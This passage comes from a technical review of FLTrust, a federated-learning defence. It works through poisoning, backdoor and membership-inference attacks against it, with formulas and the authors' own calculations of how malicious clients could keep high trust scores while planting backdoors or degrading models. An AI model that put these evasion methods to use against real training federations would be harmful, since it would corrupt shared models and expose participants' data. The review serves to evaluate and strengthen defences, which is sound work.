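The exact maximum of f can be worked out, although the paper doesn't do so. Measure vectors of multipliers with an inner product that weights each entry by wⱼ². The objective is then a product of two projections, and such a product is largest halfway between the two directions. The best multipliers have the form

aⱼ = p + q/wⱼ²

for two positive constants p and q. The resulting model is never more than 45 degrees from the honest one. When some parameters are close to zero, as in most neural networks, it is at almost exactly 45 degrees, which is also the best angle found earlier for a small group of attackers.

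The agreement means less than it seems to, because the earlier angle was between updates and this one is between models. The exact solution also concentrates the deviation on the few parameters closest to zero, where 1/wⱼ² is largest. Nothing in the objective makes the attacker choose changes that raise the error rate.

#### FLTrust's error rates under Faker

The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Wang and colleagues compared Faker with their own versions of two older attacks, one by Fang and colleagues and a later one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. They varied how many of the ten classes each client's data covered. The table gives FLTrust's error rates, with the Fang attack first in the column for older attacks.

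| Dataset | Classes per client | No attack | Older attacks | Faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 (IID) | 0.07 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 (IID) | 0.15 | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 (IID) | 0.41 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.09 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.17 | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.85 |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.12 | 0.30, 0.16 | 0.34 |
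| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 0.18 | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.82 |

Faker did the most damage in every row, but on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST with two classes per client, it beat the better of the older attacks by only 0.02. The paper's versions of the older attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. By the paper's description, its version of the Fang attack reverses randomly chosen parameters, while the original pushes each parameter against its expected direction of change.

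According to the abstract, Faker's advantage holds even with a single malicious client. Against FLTrust, one malicious client in 100 raised the error from 0.09 to 0.10 on MNIST, from 0.17 to 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.55 to 0.58 on CIFAR-10, with five classes per client. Twenty clients attacking in only one round, near the end of training, had a similarly small effect.

In one version of Faker, the malicious clients pool their local models to get a better stand-in for the root update. With pooling, FLTrust's error rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.85 to 0.89 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 0.90 on MNIST.

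#### Whole models instead of updates

We can learn little from these results about FLTrust as Cao and colleagues defined it. FLTrust compares updates, but Wang and colleagues describe a server that compares whole local models with its own clean model, which is a very different test.

Clients that start from the same global model have nearly the same parameters after a little training, even if they train towards opposite goals. Suppose each update is 1% as long as the model and perpendicular to it. If two clients' updates are exact opposites, the cosine similarity between the updates is −1, but between the resulting models it is 0.9998. A server that scores whole models gives both clients nearly full trust, so it weights them almost as a plain average would.

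The acceptance rates fit this explanation. The paper reports a 100% success rate for Faker against FLTrust, meaning that the server accepted every poisoned submission in a round. Both older attacks also reached 100% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the server had scored updates, reversing the normal changes to many parameters should have brought some scores down to zero.

How often the server accepts an attack doesn't show how much damage the attack does. In a smaller test with five clients and Reuters news articles, the server accepted the two older attacks in 32% and 25% of rounds and Faker in every round, but FLTrust's error rose from 0.45 to 0.64 under all three.

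A Faker model would look very different if it were sent to a server that scores updates. Subtracting the global model leaves the honest update plus (aⱼ − 1)·wⱼ for each parameter. Since a model usually has a much larger norm than one round's update, the second term dominates unless every multiplier is close to 1. The stand-in that justified the attack then makes up very little of what the server scores.

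An attacker could instead multiply each entry of the honest update by its own positive number. This would be a weak attack if the honest update is reasonably good, because rescaling the entries of a gradient in this way still gives a direction in which the loss falls, provided the step is small. Optimisers such as Adam deliberately do something similar by giving each parameter its own step size.

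It is also unclear how layer grouping causes errors. Multiplying the whole output layer by a positive number multiplies all the class scores equally, so the network predicts the same classes as before. In a network that uses ReLU units and has no bias terms, this is true of every layer. A malicious model with two layer multipliers may therefore classify almost as well as the honest one. The damage probably comes from how the altered scale of the layers affects later training. The paper reports that two randomly chosen parameters of the poisoned global model ended up more than 1 away from their normal values, but it doesn't trace how this led to the errors.

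#### Other problems with the figures

Some of the error rates are hard to reconcile. On MNIST, Faker raises FLTrust's error to 0.90 when each client has five classes but only to 0.34 when each has two, although clients differ more from one another in the second case. In an appendix, the error is 0.07 with a different network and a Dirichlet division of the same dataset. The tables give one figure per setting and no measure of spread, so chance may explain some of these differences.

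The figures for 50 malicious clients out of 100 are less reliable. In one table, FLTrust's error under Faker on Fashion-MNIST is 0.03, far below the 0.17 without an attack, but in another it is 0.72 for the same setting. On MNIST, the two tables give 0.11 and 0.90. At least one set is probably a misprint, so neither is safe to use.

The appendices contain the proof of Theorem 2 and tests on further datasets, but not the range of the random multipliers for FLTrust, which anyone repeating the experiment would need. The server's 100 root examples came from the test data, but they are only 1% of the 10,000 test images, so this probably had little effect on the error rates.

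Wang and colleagues credit *Hidden Vulnerabilities in Cosine Similarity based Poisoning Defense* (Kasyap and Tripathy, 2022) with showing that cosine similarity as FLTrust uses it is not robust. *Sine* (Kasyap and Tripathy, 2024) argues that similarity is not enough to stop clients from poisoning a model. The geometry described earlier supports this view, but it doesn't show how much harm a high-scoring update can do. Better experiments on that question come from work on a different attack.

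### PoisonedFL: pushing the same way in every round

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024), presented at CVPR 2025, proposes an attack called PoisonedFL. Minghong Fang and Neil Gong are also two of FLTrust's four authors, so a misreading of its rule is less likely here than in the Faker tests. The attacker knows neither the server's rule nor anything about the benign clients. It runs fake clients, such as phones simulated on a laptop, and sees only the global models that the server sends out.

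#### Why earlier attacks cancel out

A malicious update consists of a sign and a size for each parameter. If the sign for a parameter changes from one round to the next, the attack pushes it up in one round and down in the next, and much of the effect cancels. Xie and colleagues measured how often this happens on MNIST, with trimmed mean as the server's aggregation rule.

Under the Fang attack, about 10% of the malicious signs changed per round for nearly the first 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% changed per round, close to the 50% expected from random signs, and the model recovered. This fits the attack's design, which opposes the benign update. Near the end of training, that update is mostly noise, so the malicious signs keep changing too.

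#### A fixed direction with borrowed sizes

PoisonedFL avoids the problem by drawing a random sign vector s once, with +1 or −1 for each parameter, and keeping it throughout training. The attacker tries to move the model far in this direction. Almost any network becomes useless if it moves far enough in a random direction, so the attacker doesn't have to know which parameters matter.

The sizes do change from round to round, and for these the attack uses the last global change:

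1. Subtract the previous global model from the current one to get the last aggregate update.
2. Rescale the fake clients' own previous update to the same length and subtract it, which leaves an estimate of what the genuine clients sent.
3. Drop the signs of this estimate and scale it to length 1.
4. Give each entry its sign from s and multiply the whole vector by a scaling factor.

All the fake clients send the same vector, which moves each parameter by roughly as much as an honest update would, but in a direction the attacker fixed beforehand.

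The scaling factor starts at 8 times the length of the last global change. In each round, the attacker counts how many parameters of the global model have moved in the direction of s over the past 50 rounds. If the count is not significantly above chance at the 1% level, the attacker assumes the server has been filtering out its updates and multiplies the factor by 0.7, but never lowers it below 0.5.

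This last mechanism has no effect against FLTrust, where only the signs and the relative sizes of the entries matter.

#### What happened to FLTrust

The experiments had 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, so one client in six was malicious. The server picked 10% of the clients at random in each round. Its root dataset had 100 examples, or 200 for Purchase-100. These were drawn uniformly at random, so the attack didn't depend on a biased root dataset.

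The table gives FLTrust's error rates in percent. In the random attack, the fake clients send new random vectors in every round. In MPAF, an earlier attack, they pull the global model towards a random model. The next column gives the worst result of five attacks in which the attacker saw every genuine client's update.

| Dataset | No attack | Random | MPAF | Worst of five attacks that saw all updates | PoisonedFL |
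|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 88.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16.7 | 15.8 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 88.4 |
| Purchase-100 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 23.5 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.8 | 34.6 | 34.0 | 46.5 | 88.8 |

On the three image datasets, PoisonedFL reduced the model to almost random guessing, even though its attacker knew less than the attackers who failed. On Purchase-100, the earlier attacks did almost as much damage as PoisonedFL.

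The CIFAR-10 result held across six random sign vectors, with FLTrust's error between 88.2% and 90.0%. Fake clients equal to 5% of the genuine ones were enough to break FLTrust on this dataset, and the attack worked whether or not the clients' data were IID. FLTrust had looked more robust in the original tests, where malicious clients making up 20% of the total added at most 0.03 to the error when the root data were representative.

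The same paper tested whether an attacker without data could imitate honest clients. Xie and colleagues reconstructed artificial training data from the first 40 global models. Classifiers trained on these data misclassified only 9.9% of real MNIST images and 24.7% of Fashion-MNIST images. The fake clients then trained on the artificial data and used the resulting updates in Min-Max, an attack that moves the malicious update as far from the genuine updates as the spread among them allows. FLTrust's error on MNIST was 3.7%, compared with 12.6% when the attacker saw the genuine updates, so even good artificial data were a poor substitute for real updates in this attack.

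#### How a random direction earns trust

PoisonedFL's updates can accumulate an effect under FLTrust, even though FLTrust should give them little weight. They follow a random direction, which is almost perpendicular to any root update, so their cosine with it should be close to zero. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how the effect can accumulate.

Let u be the root update scaled to length 1, and let v hold the sizes of the malicious update's entries, also scaled to length 1. If the signs in s are random, the cosine between the two updates has an average of zero and a typical size of

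σ = √(Σ vⱼ²uⱼ²)

If all parameters have equal sizes, σ is 1/√d, or 0.0027 for the MNIST network, which has roughly 140,000 parameters. Matching the sizes to those in the root update raises σ to √(3/d), or 0.0046, if the root update's entries follow a normal distribution. If only 1% of the root update's entries were nonzero, and those were equal in size, σ would be 0.027, ten times the first value.

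The cosine between the attacker's update and the root update is positive in about half the rounds. FLTrust gives the attacker's update a small positive weight in those rounds and clips its weight to zero in the others, so every push moves the model the same way along the fixed direction s. Without clipping, negative scores would push the model back, and the pushes would cancel on average.

For 24 fake and 120 genuine clients in a round, a benign cosine of 0.2 and σ = 0.0046, the average push along s is about 0.0018 times the length of the root update. If that length stayed the same, the pushes would add up to 11 times the length over the 6,000 rounds of the MNIST experiment. If the attacker redrew the direction each round, the pushes would mostly cancel and total about 0.25 times the length. This difference is consistent with the random attack's failure in the table.

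Rescaling also helps the attacker, because it gives every malicious update with a positive score the same length as the root update before averaging. FLTrust does limit how far the attacker can move the model, since no aggregate update can be longer than that round's root update. But the root update gets longer when the model does badly on the root data, so damaging the model lets the attacker take larger steps.

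The relative sizes seem to matter at least as much as the fixed signs. MPAF also pulls towards one random model, and its direction should stay nearly constant if that model is far away and FLTrust keeps the global model from moving much. Yet MPAF had almost no effect on FLTrust. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that matched sizes did substantially more damage to FLTrust than equal sizes. The formula for σ predicts such an advantage.

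#### A result that is still hard to explain

The ratchet should stop long before the model becomes useless. Once the model has moved far enough along s to make mistakes on the root data, training on those data pulls it back, and the root update gains a component against s. With σ at 0.0046, a cosine of only −0.01 would keep the malicious score at zero in nearly every round.

In the experiments on Purchase-100, fake clients with no data received about as much trust on average as benign clients. Each fake client's share of the total trust averaged 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.010 across rounds, while each benign client's share averaged 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.002. The fake clients' large variation between rounds is roughly what random cosine similarities would produce when negative values are clipped to zero, since the standard deviation of such values is about 1.5 times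 their average.

The averages could be this close if benign scores were very low. Purchase-100 has 100 classes, so if they are equally common, 200 uniformly drawn root examples include about two per class on average and miss about 13 classes. A root update from so few examples may be barely more aligned with a typical client's update than with a random direction.

The final models are harder to explain. Under PoisonedFL, every parameter of the Purchase-100 model had moved in the direction of s by the end, and the model was 391 units from its starting point, compared with 27 to 45 units under the other attacks. The lengths of the root updates must therefore have added up to at least 391. Updates that large suggest that the model was doing badly on the root data for much of the training, even though the fake clients kept their trust scores.

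One possible explanation is that the network had already collapsed. A broken network may pass useful gradients to only a few parameters, such as the biases of its output layer. With so few parameters, a random sign pattern can match the root update well by chance. This would explain why the malicious updates continued to receive trust after the collapse, but not how the collapse began. Recording the cosines in each round would help test this explanation, and others can do so because Xie and colleagues released their code.

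#### Where the attack applies

FLTrust scores each round independently, so it can't detect that the signs in a client's updates never change. Xie and colleagues tested a separate detector that counts sign changes over time. It caught the original attack, but on CIFAR-10 the fake clients evaded it by randomly flipping about 8% of their signs each round and making those entries very small. Adding enough random noise to each fake client's update defeated another detector, which looked for clients that send nearly identical updates.

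The attack needs many fake clients, which are easy to create when anyone with a phone can join. It is harder when the clients are a few banks or hospitals that check one another before training begins, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. But a dishonest member of such a group would have its own data, and could use its honest update in place of the root update.

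## Can a backdoor or a privacy attack pass the root-data check?

An untargeted attack eventually makes the model fail on the root data, even if the attacker never sees the root update, and training on those data then counteracts the damage. But a model with a working backdoor can still classify every root example correctly, because clean root data contain no trigger. Attacks on clients' privacy also leave ordinary accuracy mostly intact. For either attack, a malicious client can send a mostly honest update with a small malicious part added.

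### What a small added part costs

The calculations under this heading are original to this report. Suppose a malicious client trains honestly, then adds a part that is perpendicular to both its honest update and the root update. If the added part is k times as long as the honest one, the client's trust score falls by a factor of

1 / √(1 + k²)

With k = 1/3, an update that was perfectly aligned with the root update still has a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with it, and an honest update's score of 0.6 falls only to 0.57.

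The table shows how far 20 such clients, alongside 80 benign ones, move the aggregate update in the added direction in one round. Distances are in multiples of the length of an honest update, which is assumed to equal the length of the root update.

| Length of added part (k) | Trust score kept | Push under plain averaging | Push under FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 | 95% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
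| 1 | 71% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 2% | 10 | 0.005 |

FLTrust almost eliminates a large added part but barely affects a small one. The attacker again does best at about 45 degrees, where the two parts are equally long. Benign clients have no examples with the trigger, so their training doesn't directly oppose the added part, which can build up over many rounds.

Whether the added part is perpendicular to the root update depends on which inputs the attacker targets. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) studies backdoors that work on unaltered inputs. If an attacker wants the model to classify all dogs as trucks, correctly labelled dogs in the root data would provide evidence against that change. But the attacker might target only aeroplanes in the colours of Southwest Airlines, or an animal such as a camel that appears in nobody's training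 data. A hundred root images would almost certainly include neither, so they would give the server little or no evidence against the change.

A more conspicuous trigger also lets the attacker change the weights less. If a trigger shifts the inputs to a network's last layer twice as far, half the change in the weights raises the target class's score by the same amount. *When Does Trust Help?* reports a related pattern in network intrusion detection, where trust-based defences forced attackers to use larger triggers but couldn't rule out a backdoor. On one dataset, these defences cut a strong backdoor's success rate from 0.999 to between 0.40 and 0.59, but on another the same trigger defeated every method. The range covers several defences, so it isn't a measurement of FLTrust itself.

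### Why the Scaling attack failed

The main evidence that FLTrust stops backdoors comes from tests against the Scaling attack. Cao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on at most 3% of test examples at their default settings, with 20% of the clients malicious. They counted a success when the model gave the attacker's label to an example that carried the trigger but belonged to another class. Each cell below gives the error on ordinary test examples, then the attack's success rate.

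| Dataset | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.5 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.05 / 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.11 / 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.22 / 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.02 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.81 | 0.04 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.03 |

Not every attack success rate of 1.00 in the table reflects a working backdoor. With plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the error on ordinary examples was 0.90, which is what a model would score if it gave every image the target label. The comparison with trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 is more informative because the model stayed usable. The backdoor worked 96% of the time under trimmed mean and 2% of the time under FLTrust.

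The Scaling attack relies on the size of its malicious updates, which FLTrust's rescaling cancels exactly. Against the version without rescaling, the attack wrecked the model, but its backdoor trigger worked only 8% of the time.

Rescaling can't be the whole explanation, though, because even after rescaling, a fifth of the clients still send updates from training on trigger examples in every round. On MNIST-0.5, the attack's success rate stayed close to zero even when 95% of the clients were malicious.

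A likely reason is that ordinary backdoor training makes the added part very large, through the same hundredfold effect of wrong labels that makes poisoned root data dangerous. If a client adds trigger copies of half its examples, the added part could be about 50 times as long as the honest part, and the client would keep only 2% of its score.

Even that wouldn't protect a model when 95 of 100 clients are malicious, because together they would still hold 28% of the trust. The malicious clients' scores must have been closer to zero. This could happen if the training also affected ordinary images. Until a model has learned to recognise the trigger, a 7 with a trigger looks much like any other 7, so training on it with the label 0 also makes the model more likely to classify ordinary 7s as 0s. The root update opposes that change. The malicious clients' trust scores in each round would show whether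 this explanation is right.

If this explanation is right, FLTrust stopped the Scaling attack partly because the attacker didn't try to make the malicious updates resemble honest ones. An attacker could reduce the weight of the trigger examples, or train on fewer of them, and keep most of the trust score.

### A backdoor in a pretrained model

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested a simpler backdoor on their sketch classifier in 2026. The malicious clients trained on images with a pixel trigger but otherwise followed the protocol, without enlarging their updates or limiting the updates' angle. With 30% of the ten clients malicious, the trigger worked 21.9% of the time under plain averaging and 1.8% under FLTrust. With half the clients malicious, it worked 31.3% and 4.0% of the time, respectively. FLTrust caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy.

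These results favour FLTrust, but the backdoor was weak even under plain averaging, where it worked only 54.7% of the time when every client was malicious. The clients could change only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters, so they couldn't train the earlier layers to detect the trigger.

The presence of honest clients seems to matter more here than the length of the updates, although short updates could also have helped. Most of the root images came from data the model had already trained on centrally, so the root update was probably short. FLTrust would then have shortened every client's update, whatever its trust score, and any backdoor would have grown slowly. But short updates would also have slowed the attack when every client was malicious, and FLTrust gave no protection in that case.

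Every client had a positive trust score in every round, so FLTrust must have limited the backdoor without excluding anyone. Rescaling may have helped, because wrong labels tend to make updates longer even when the attacker doesn't multiply them.

### Training a backdoor to keep its score

An attacker who knows the rule can make a good trust score part of its training goal. In a general form, the malicious client looks for a model w that minimises

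L_clean(w) + β·L_trigger(w) + λ·max(0, τ − cos(w − wᵗ, ĝ₀))²

The first term is the ordinary loss on correctly labelled examples, and the second is the loss on trigger examples with the attacker's label. The third penalizes the update only when its cosine similarity to ĝ₀, the attacker's stand-in for the root update (such as its own honest update), falls below a chosen limit τ. The current global model is wᵗ, and β and λ set the weight of each goal. Against other defences, the attacker might also limit the update's length, ‖w − wᵗ‖, but FLTrust rescales the update anyway.

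Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already proposed adding a term with a fixed weight to the loss to evade detection. The attacker has to find a good weight by trial and error. If it is too small, the update looks suspicious, and if it is too large, the model doesn't learn the backdoor. Finding a good weight is harder when a defence uses several measures, because a measure with small values can have almost no effect on the total.

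#### Adapting to several measures at once

*Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Krauß, König and colleagues, NDSS 2024) presents AutoAdapt, a method that adjusts these weights automatically. The attacker first trains honest models on the devices it controls and records the lowest and highest value of each measure, such as cosine distance. A malicious model must stay within these limits. The attacker then trains the backdoor without these limits for several passes over the data before turning them on.

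Each end of a range becomes a separate constraint, written as hⱼ ≤ 0, with its own multiplier μⱼ. The attacker minimises

f + (1/2a) · Σ [max(0, μⱼ + a·hⱼ)² − μⱼ²]

where f is the loss for the ordinary task and the backdoor, and a is a fixed positive number. After each step, μⱼ increases by a·hⱼ if the model still violates the constraint and returns to zero if it doesn't.

Suppose the cosine must be at least 0.5 but is currently 0.3, and a is 10. The violation is 0.2, so the constraint starts with a weight of 2 in the gradient. If the first step doesn't improve the cosine, the weight rises to 4 and keeps growing until it does. Once the cosine reaches 0.5, training continues as if the constraint weren't there. Each constraint has its own multiplier, so the others can't outweigh one whose values are small.

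In the main experiments, nine of 20 clients were malicious and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to label green cars as birds. The hardest test limited both cosine and Euclidean distance in each of seven layers, with 28 constraints in total. AutoAdapt met 26 of them and missed the other two by a negligible amount. The backdoor had 100% accuracy in the combined model. Meeting constraints this precisely would also matter against a server that scored updates layer by layer.

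The method was also fast. Training took 10.9 seconds without any limits, 20.5 seconds with AutoAdapt active for three passes over the data, and 229 seconds when the attacker tried nine fixed weights in turn.

Krauß and colleagues used AutoAdapt to get past a defence that clusters models by cosine distance, as well as FoolsGold, Krum and a variant of Krum that averages several updates. They did not test FLTrust. Their cosine measure compares a client's whole model with the global model, so doing well on it doesn't show that the client's update would have a high cosine similarity to a root update.

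An attack on FLTrust would also need a different kind of limit. A filter accepts or rejects a model, so the attacker only has to get inside the accepted range. FLTrust gives more weight for every increase in the cosine, and an unusually high score doesn't hurt the attacker. An attacker would therefore drop the upper limit and choose the lower one to balance trust against the strength of the backdoor. In the setting of the first table, the best lower limit is about 70% of the client's honest score. The attacker can measure this against its honest update, which AutoAdapt already requires it to compute.

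#### Limits on distance instead of angle

Neves's MIGO attack keeps malicious models close to the global model. In each round, it pulls the malicious model back whenever its distance from the global model exceeds a set limit, then applies a tighter limit at the end of the round. The attack starts late in training, when honest updates have become small and are less likely to erase the backdoor. Neves reports backdoor accuracy above 90%, and some success even when only 0.1% of clients are malicious, if the attack lasts long enough.

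Pulling a model straight back towards the global model shortens its update but doesn't change its direction, so it makes no difference under FLTrust. MIGO's limits on distance therefore don't control the trust score. Its other features could still help against FLTrust, especially its use of correctly labelled examples alongside the backdoor ones, which keeps part of the update similar to an honest client's.

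A literature search found no published test of FLTrust against a backdoor trained to stay within a cosine limit. The adaptive attack in the FLTrust paper was untargeted, so it wasn't a backdoor. The low success rates above come from backdoors whose designers didn't try to control the angle.

### Revealing who is in the training data

A malicious client can also shape its updates to learn about other clients' data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a record and tries to find out whether another client trained on it. If hospitals train a model together, the answer could reveal that a particular person was a patient.

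*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, ICCV 2025) proposes such an attack, called FedPoisonMIA. The malicious client assigns random wrong labels to the records it wants to check and trains on them, which makes the global model more likely to misclassify those records. If a benign client has one of them with the correct label, its training counteracts this effect. The attacker therefore takes a correct prediction as a sign that the record is in someone's training data.

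Wrong labels alone would make the update stand out, so the attacker adds a gradient from correctly labelled examples:

g_malicious = α·g_attack + g_mask

The attacker makes the largest angle between the malicious update and any benign update as wide as possible without exceeding the largest angle between two benign updates. It first picks the correctly labelled examples one at a time, always taking the one that best serves this goal, and then adjusts α. An attacker with full knowledge uses the benign clients' actual updates, while one with partial knowledge has only the updates of the clients it controls.

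On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attacker who only queried the model identified 61.6% of records correctly under plain averaging when clients' data differed. FedPoisonMIA reached 89.7% with full knowledge and 85.7% with partial knowledge. These figures probably overstate how accurate all the attacks would be in practice, because Mo and colleagues report accuracy in the best round of training. A real attacker doesn't know the right answers, so it can't tell which round that is.

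Mo and colleagues cite FLTrust but did not test it. Their results for median, trimmed mean and other defences don't show how FLTrust would perform, because those defences have no root update.

Under the noise model from earlier, the angle limit would keep a malicious update's trust score positive. In that model, every benign update has a cosine of b with a perfect root update and b² with every other benign update. A malicious update within the limit has a cosine of at least b² with each benign one. With many benign clients, averaging their updates cancels the noise, so the malicious update must have a cosine of at least b with the root update and would score at least as well as a benign client.

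Real clients differ from one another more than this model allows. FedPoisonMIA's clients send a single gradient per round, and benign updates in that kind of training are often more than 90 degrees apart. The attack's limit then allows malicious updates that point away from the root update, which FLTrust would ignore. Because the attack goes as close to its limit as it can, its trust score could fall to zero in those rounds. An attacker who knew the server used FLTrust could avoid this by measuring the angle to a stand-in for the root update instead.

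## How much protection did FLTrust keep in later tests?

Without any attack, FLTrust misclassified 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images in its original experiments, 35% in the PoisonedFL tests and 41% in the Faker tests with IID data. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 48%. An error rate of 45% under attack would therefore suggest serious damage in the original experiments, but it would be slightly better than the no-attack result in *Poisoning with A Pill*. A fair comparison between papers needs a measure that depends less on the model's accuracy without an attack.

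### How to compare the tests

The margin compares FLTrust with itself. It is large if an attack adds little to FLTrust's error while the model, the data and the root dataset stay the same. A second comparison runs the same attack against plain averaging, which has no defence. If the attack adds 0.50 to the error under plain averaging and 0.10 under FLTrust, then FLTrust has prevented 80% of the damage:

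damage prevented = 1 − (error added under FLTrust) / (error added under plain averaging)

Comparing FLTrust with plain averaging shows when an attack is too weak to test a defence. In one run by Perifanis and Pavlidis, half of the ten clients relabelled their drawings of circles as donuts, and FLTrust's model mistook only 0.6% of circles for donuts. Plain averaging gave the same 0.6%, as did training without an attack, so the low rate isn't evidence that FLTrust protected the model. The five malicious clients held only 21% of the circle drawings, too few to change what the model learned. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that tests backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions, found that popular attacks and defences both performed worse than previously claimed.

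The ratio can mislead when an attacker shapes its updates to pass a filter, because this often makes them less harmful to plain averaging. In that case, it is fairer to compare how each rule performs under the attack that damages it most.

Even so, these measures don't make results from all papers comparable. Skewed client data lower the benign clients' trust scores, which gives malicious clients more weight. Training for only one step per round can have the same effect. If the server picks only some of the clients in each round, the malicious share of those picked varies between rounds. With 50 clients, ten of them malicious, and 20 picked at random, that share is typically between 13% and 27%.

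The source of the root data also matters. *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* (2026), a benchmark with patient data spread over several sites, gives FLTrust 100 root records from the honest majority's training data and acknowledges that this favours FLTrust. The benchmark controls the other differences well. Each random seed fixes the sites' data, the initial models and the later random choices, so every method is tested on the same federation. The benchmark repeats the comparison with 20 seeds, far more than most tests of FLTrust use.

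### Hiding an attack in a small part of the network

In a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Guo and colleagues argue that changing every parameter, as most attacks do, is inefficient because many parameters hardly affect a network's predictions and changing them makes an attack easier to detect. Their method confines an existing attack to a narrow subnetwork, which they call a pill. They applied it to the Trim, Krum and Min-Max attacks and to sign flipping, in which a malicious client reverses and enlarges its update.

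The method has four steps:

1. Choose the pill. Start from a random neuron in the first layer. In each later layer, pick the neuron with the largest total weight from those already chosen. The last two layers contribute one neuron per class.
2. Poison it. Run the existing attack, but keep only its changes to the pill's weights. The attack starts from a model that the malicious clients have trained for extra passes over their pooled data.
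3. Hide it in honest training. Average the malicious clients' honest updates and insert the poisoned weights. Push the weights that connect the pill to the rest of the network towards zero, so that the other neurons can't interfere with it.
4. Adjust the proportions. Alternately enlarge the honest part and shrink the pill's part until the update is similar enough to the honest average. Then rescale it to pass checks based on distance.

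By this report's count from the published architecture, the pill contains about 280 of the roughly 140,000 parameters in the network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. But about 15,000 weights connect it to the other neurons, so the attack interferes with around a ninth of the network.

The attacker can keep the same pill throughout training or look for a new one when the global model stops absorbing the poisoned weights. Keeping the same pill lets the changes build up over many rounds, as PoisonedFL's fixed direction does.

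#### Why the attack can earn trust

The attacker doesn't know the server's rule or its root update, but the attack is still partly adapted to FLTrust. Guo and colleagues chose the extra training in step 2 after measuring that it made malicious updates less opposed to FLTrust's root update. However, nobody optimised the attack against the full scoring rule.

Step 4 suits FLTrust particularly well. It sets the required similarity at the highest cosine between any malicious client's honest update and the average of those updates. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows the effect on the trust score under the earlier noise model, in which each honest update has cosine b with a perfect root update.

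The average of the m malicious clients' honest updates has a cosine of √((1 + (m − 1)·b²)/m) with each of those updates and b·√m / √(1 + (m − 1)·b²) with the root update. If a malicious client meets the typical similarity, which is the first cosine, and the pill's part is perpendicular to both the average and the root update, the client's trust score is the product of the two cosines, which is exactly b. It therefore scores as well as a typical benign client, even though the attacker never sees the root update. For b = 0.6 and ten malicious clients, the two cosines are 0.65 and 0.92.

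Real poisoned weights may partly oppose the root update, which would lower the score. The required similarity is the highest among the malicious clients rather than the typical one, which would raise the score slightly.

#### What happened to FLTrust

The tests used 50 clients for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10. According to the extended version of *Poisoning with A Pill* (2024), the server took its root dataset from the training data before dividing the rest among the clients, and the error rates are averages over five runs. The MNIST results also come from the extended version.

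The next table gives the worst error across the four original attacks and their four strengthened versions. The last column applies the formula above to these errors.

| Dataset and client data | Malicious clients | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst attack | Plain averaging, no attack | Plain averaging, worst attack | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 20% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 94% |
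| MNIST, non-IID | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 10% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 10% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, IID | 20% | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 44% |
| Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | 20% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 20% | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 20% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 7% |

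FLTrust prevented nearly all the damage on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, its protection fell by about half when the share of malicious clients rose from 10% to 20%. Dividing the data unevenly among clients made little difference, but every client probably still had examples of every class, because Guo and colleagues divided the data by the same general method as Fang and colleagues.

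Without the pill, the four attacks had little effect on FLTrust in most settings. They raised its error by at most 0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The exception was Min-Max on MNIST with non-IID data, which raised the error from 0.04 to 0.16. Adding the pill to that attack lowered the error to 0.08, so the pill doesn't always strengthen an attack.

The attacks also differed widely in effect once they had the pill. On Fashion-MNIST with IID data and 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error was 0.12 under sign flipping, 0.16 under Krum, 0.30 under Min-Max and 0.58 under Trim. Guo and colleagues write that every strengthened attack except sign flipping bypassed all the defences in this test. They therefore count the rise from 0.11 to 0.16 under Krum as a bypass, although a provider might well accept that much extra error during an attack.

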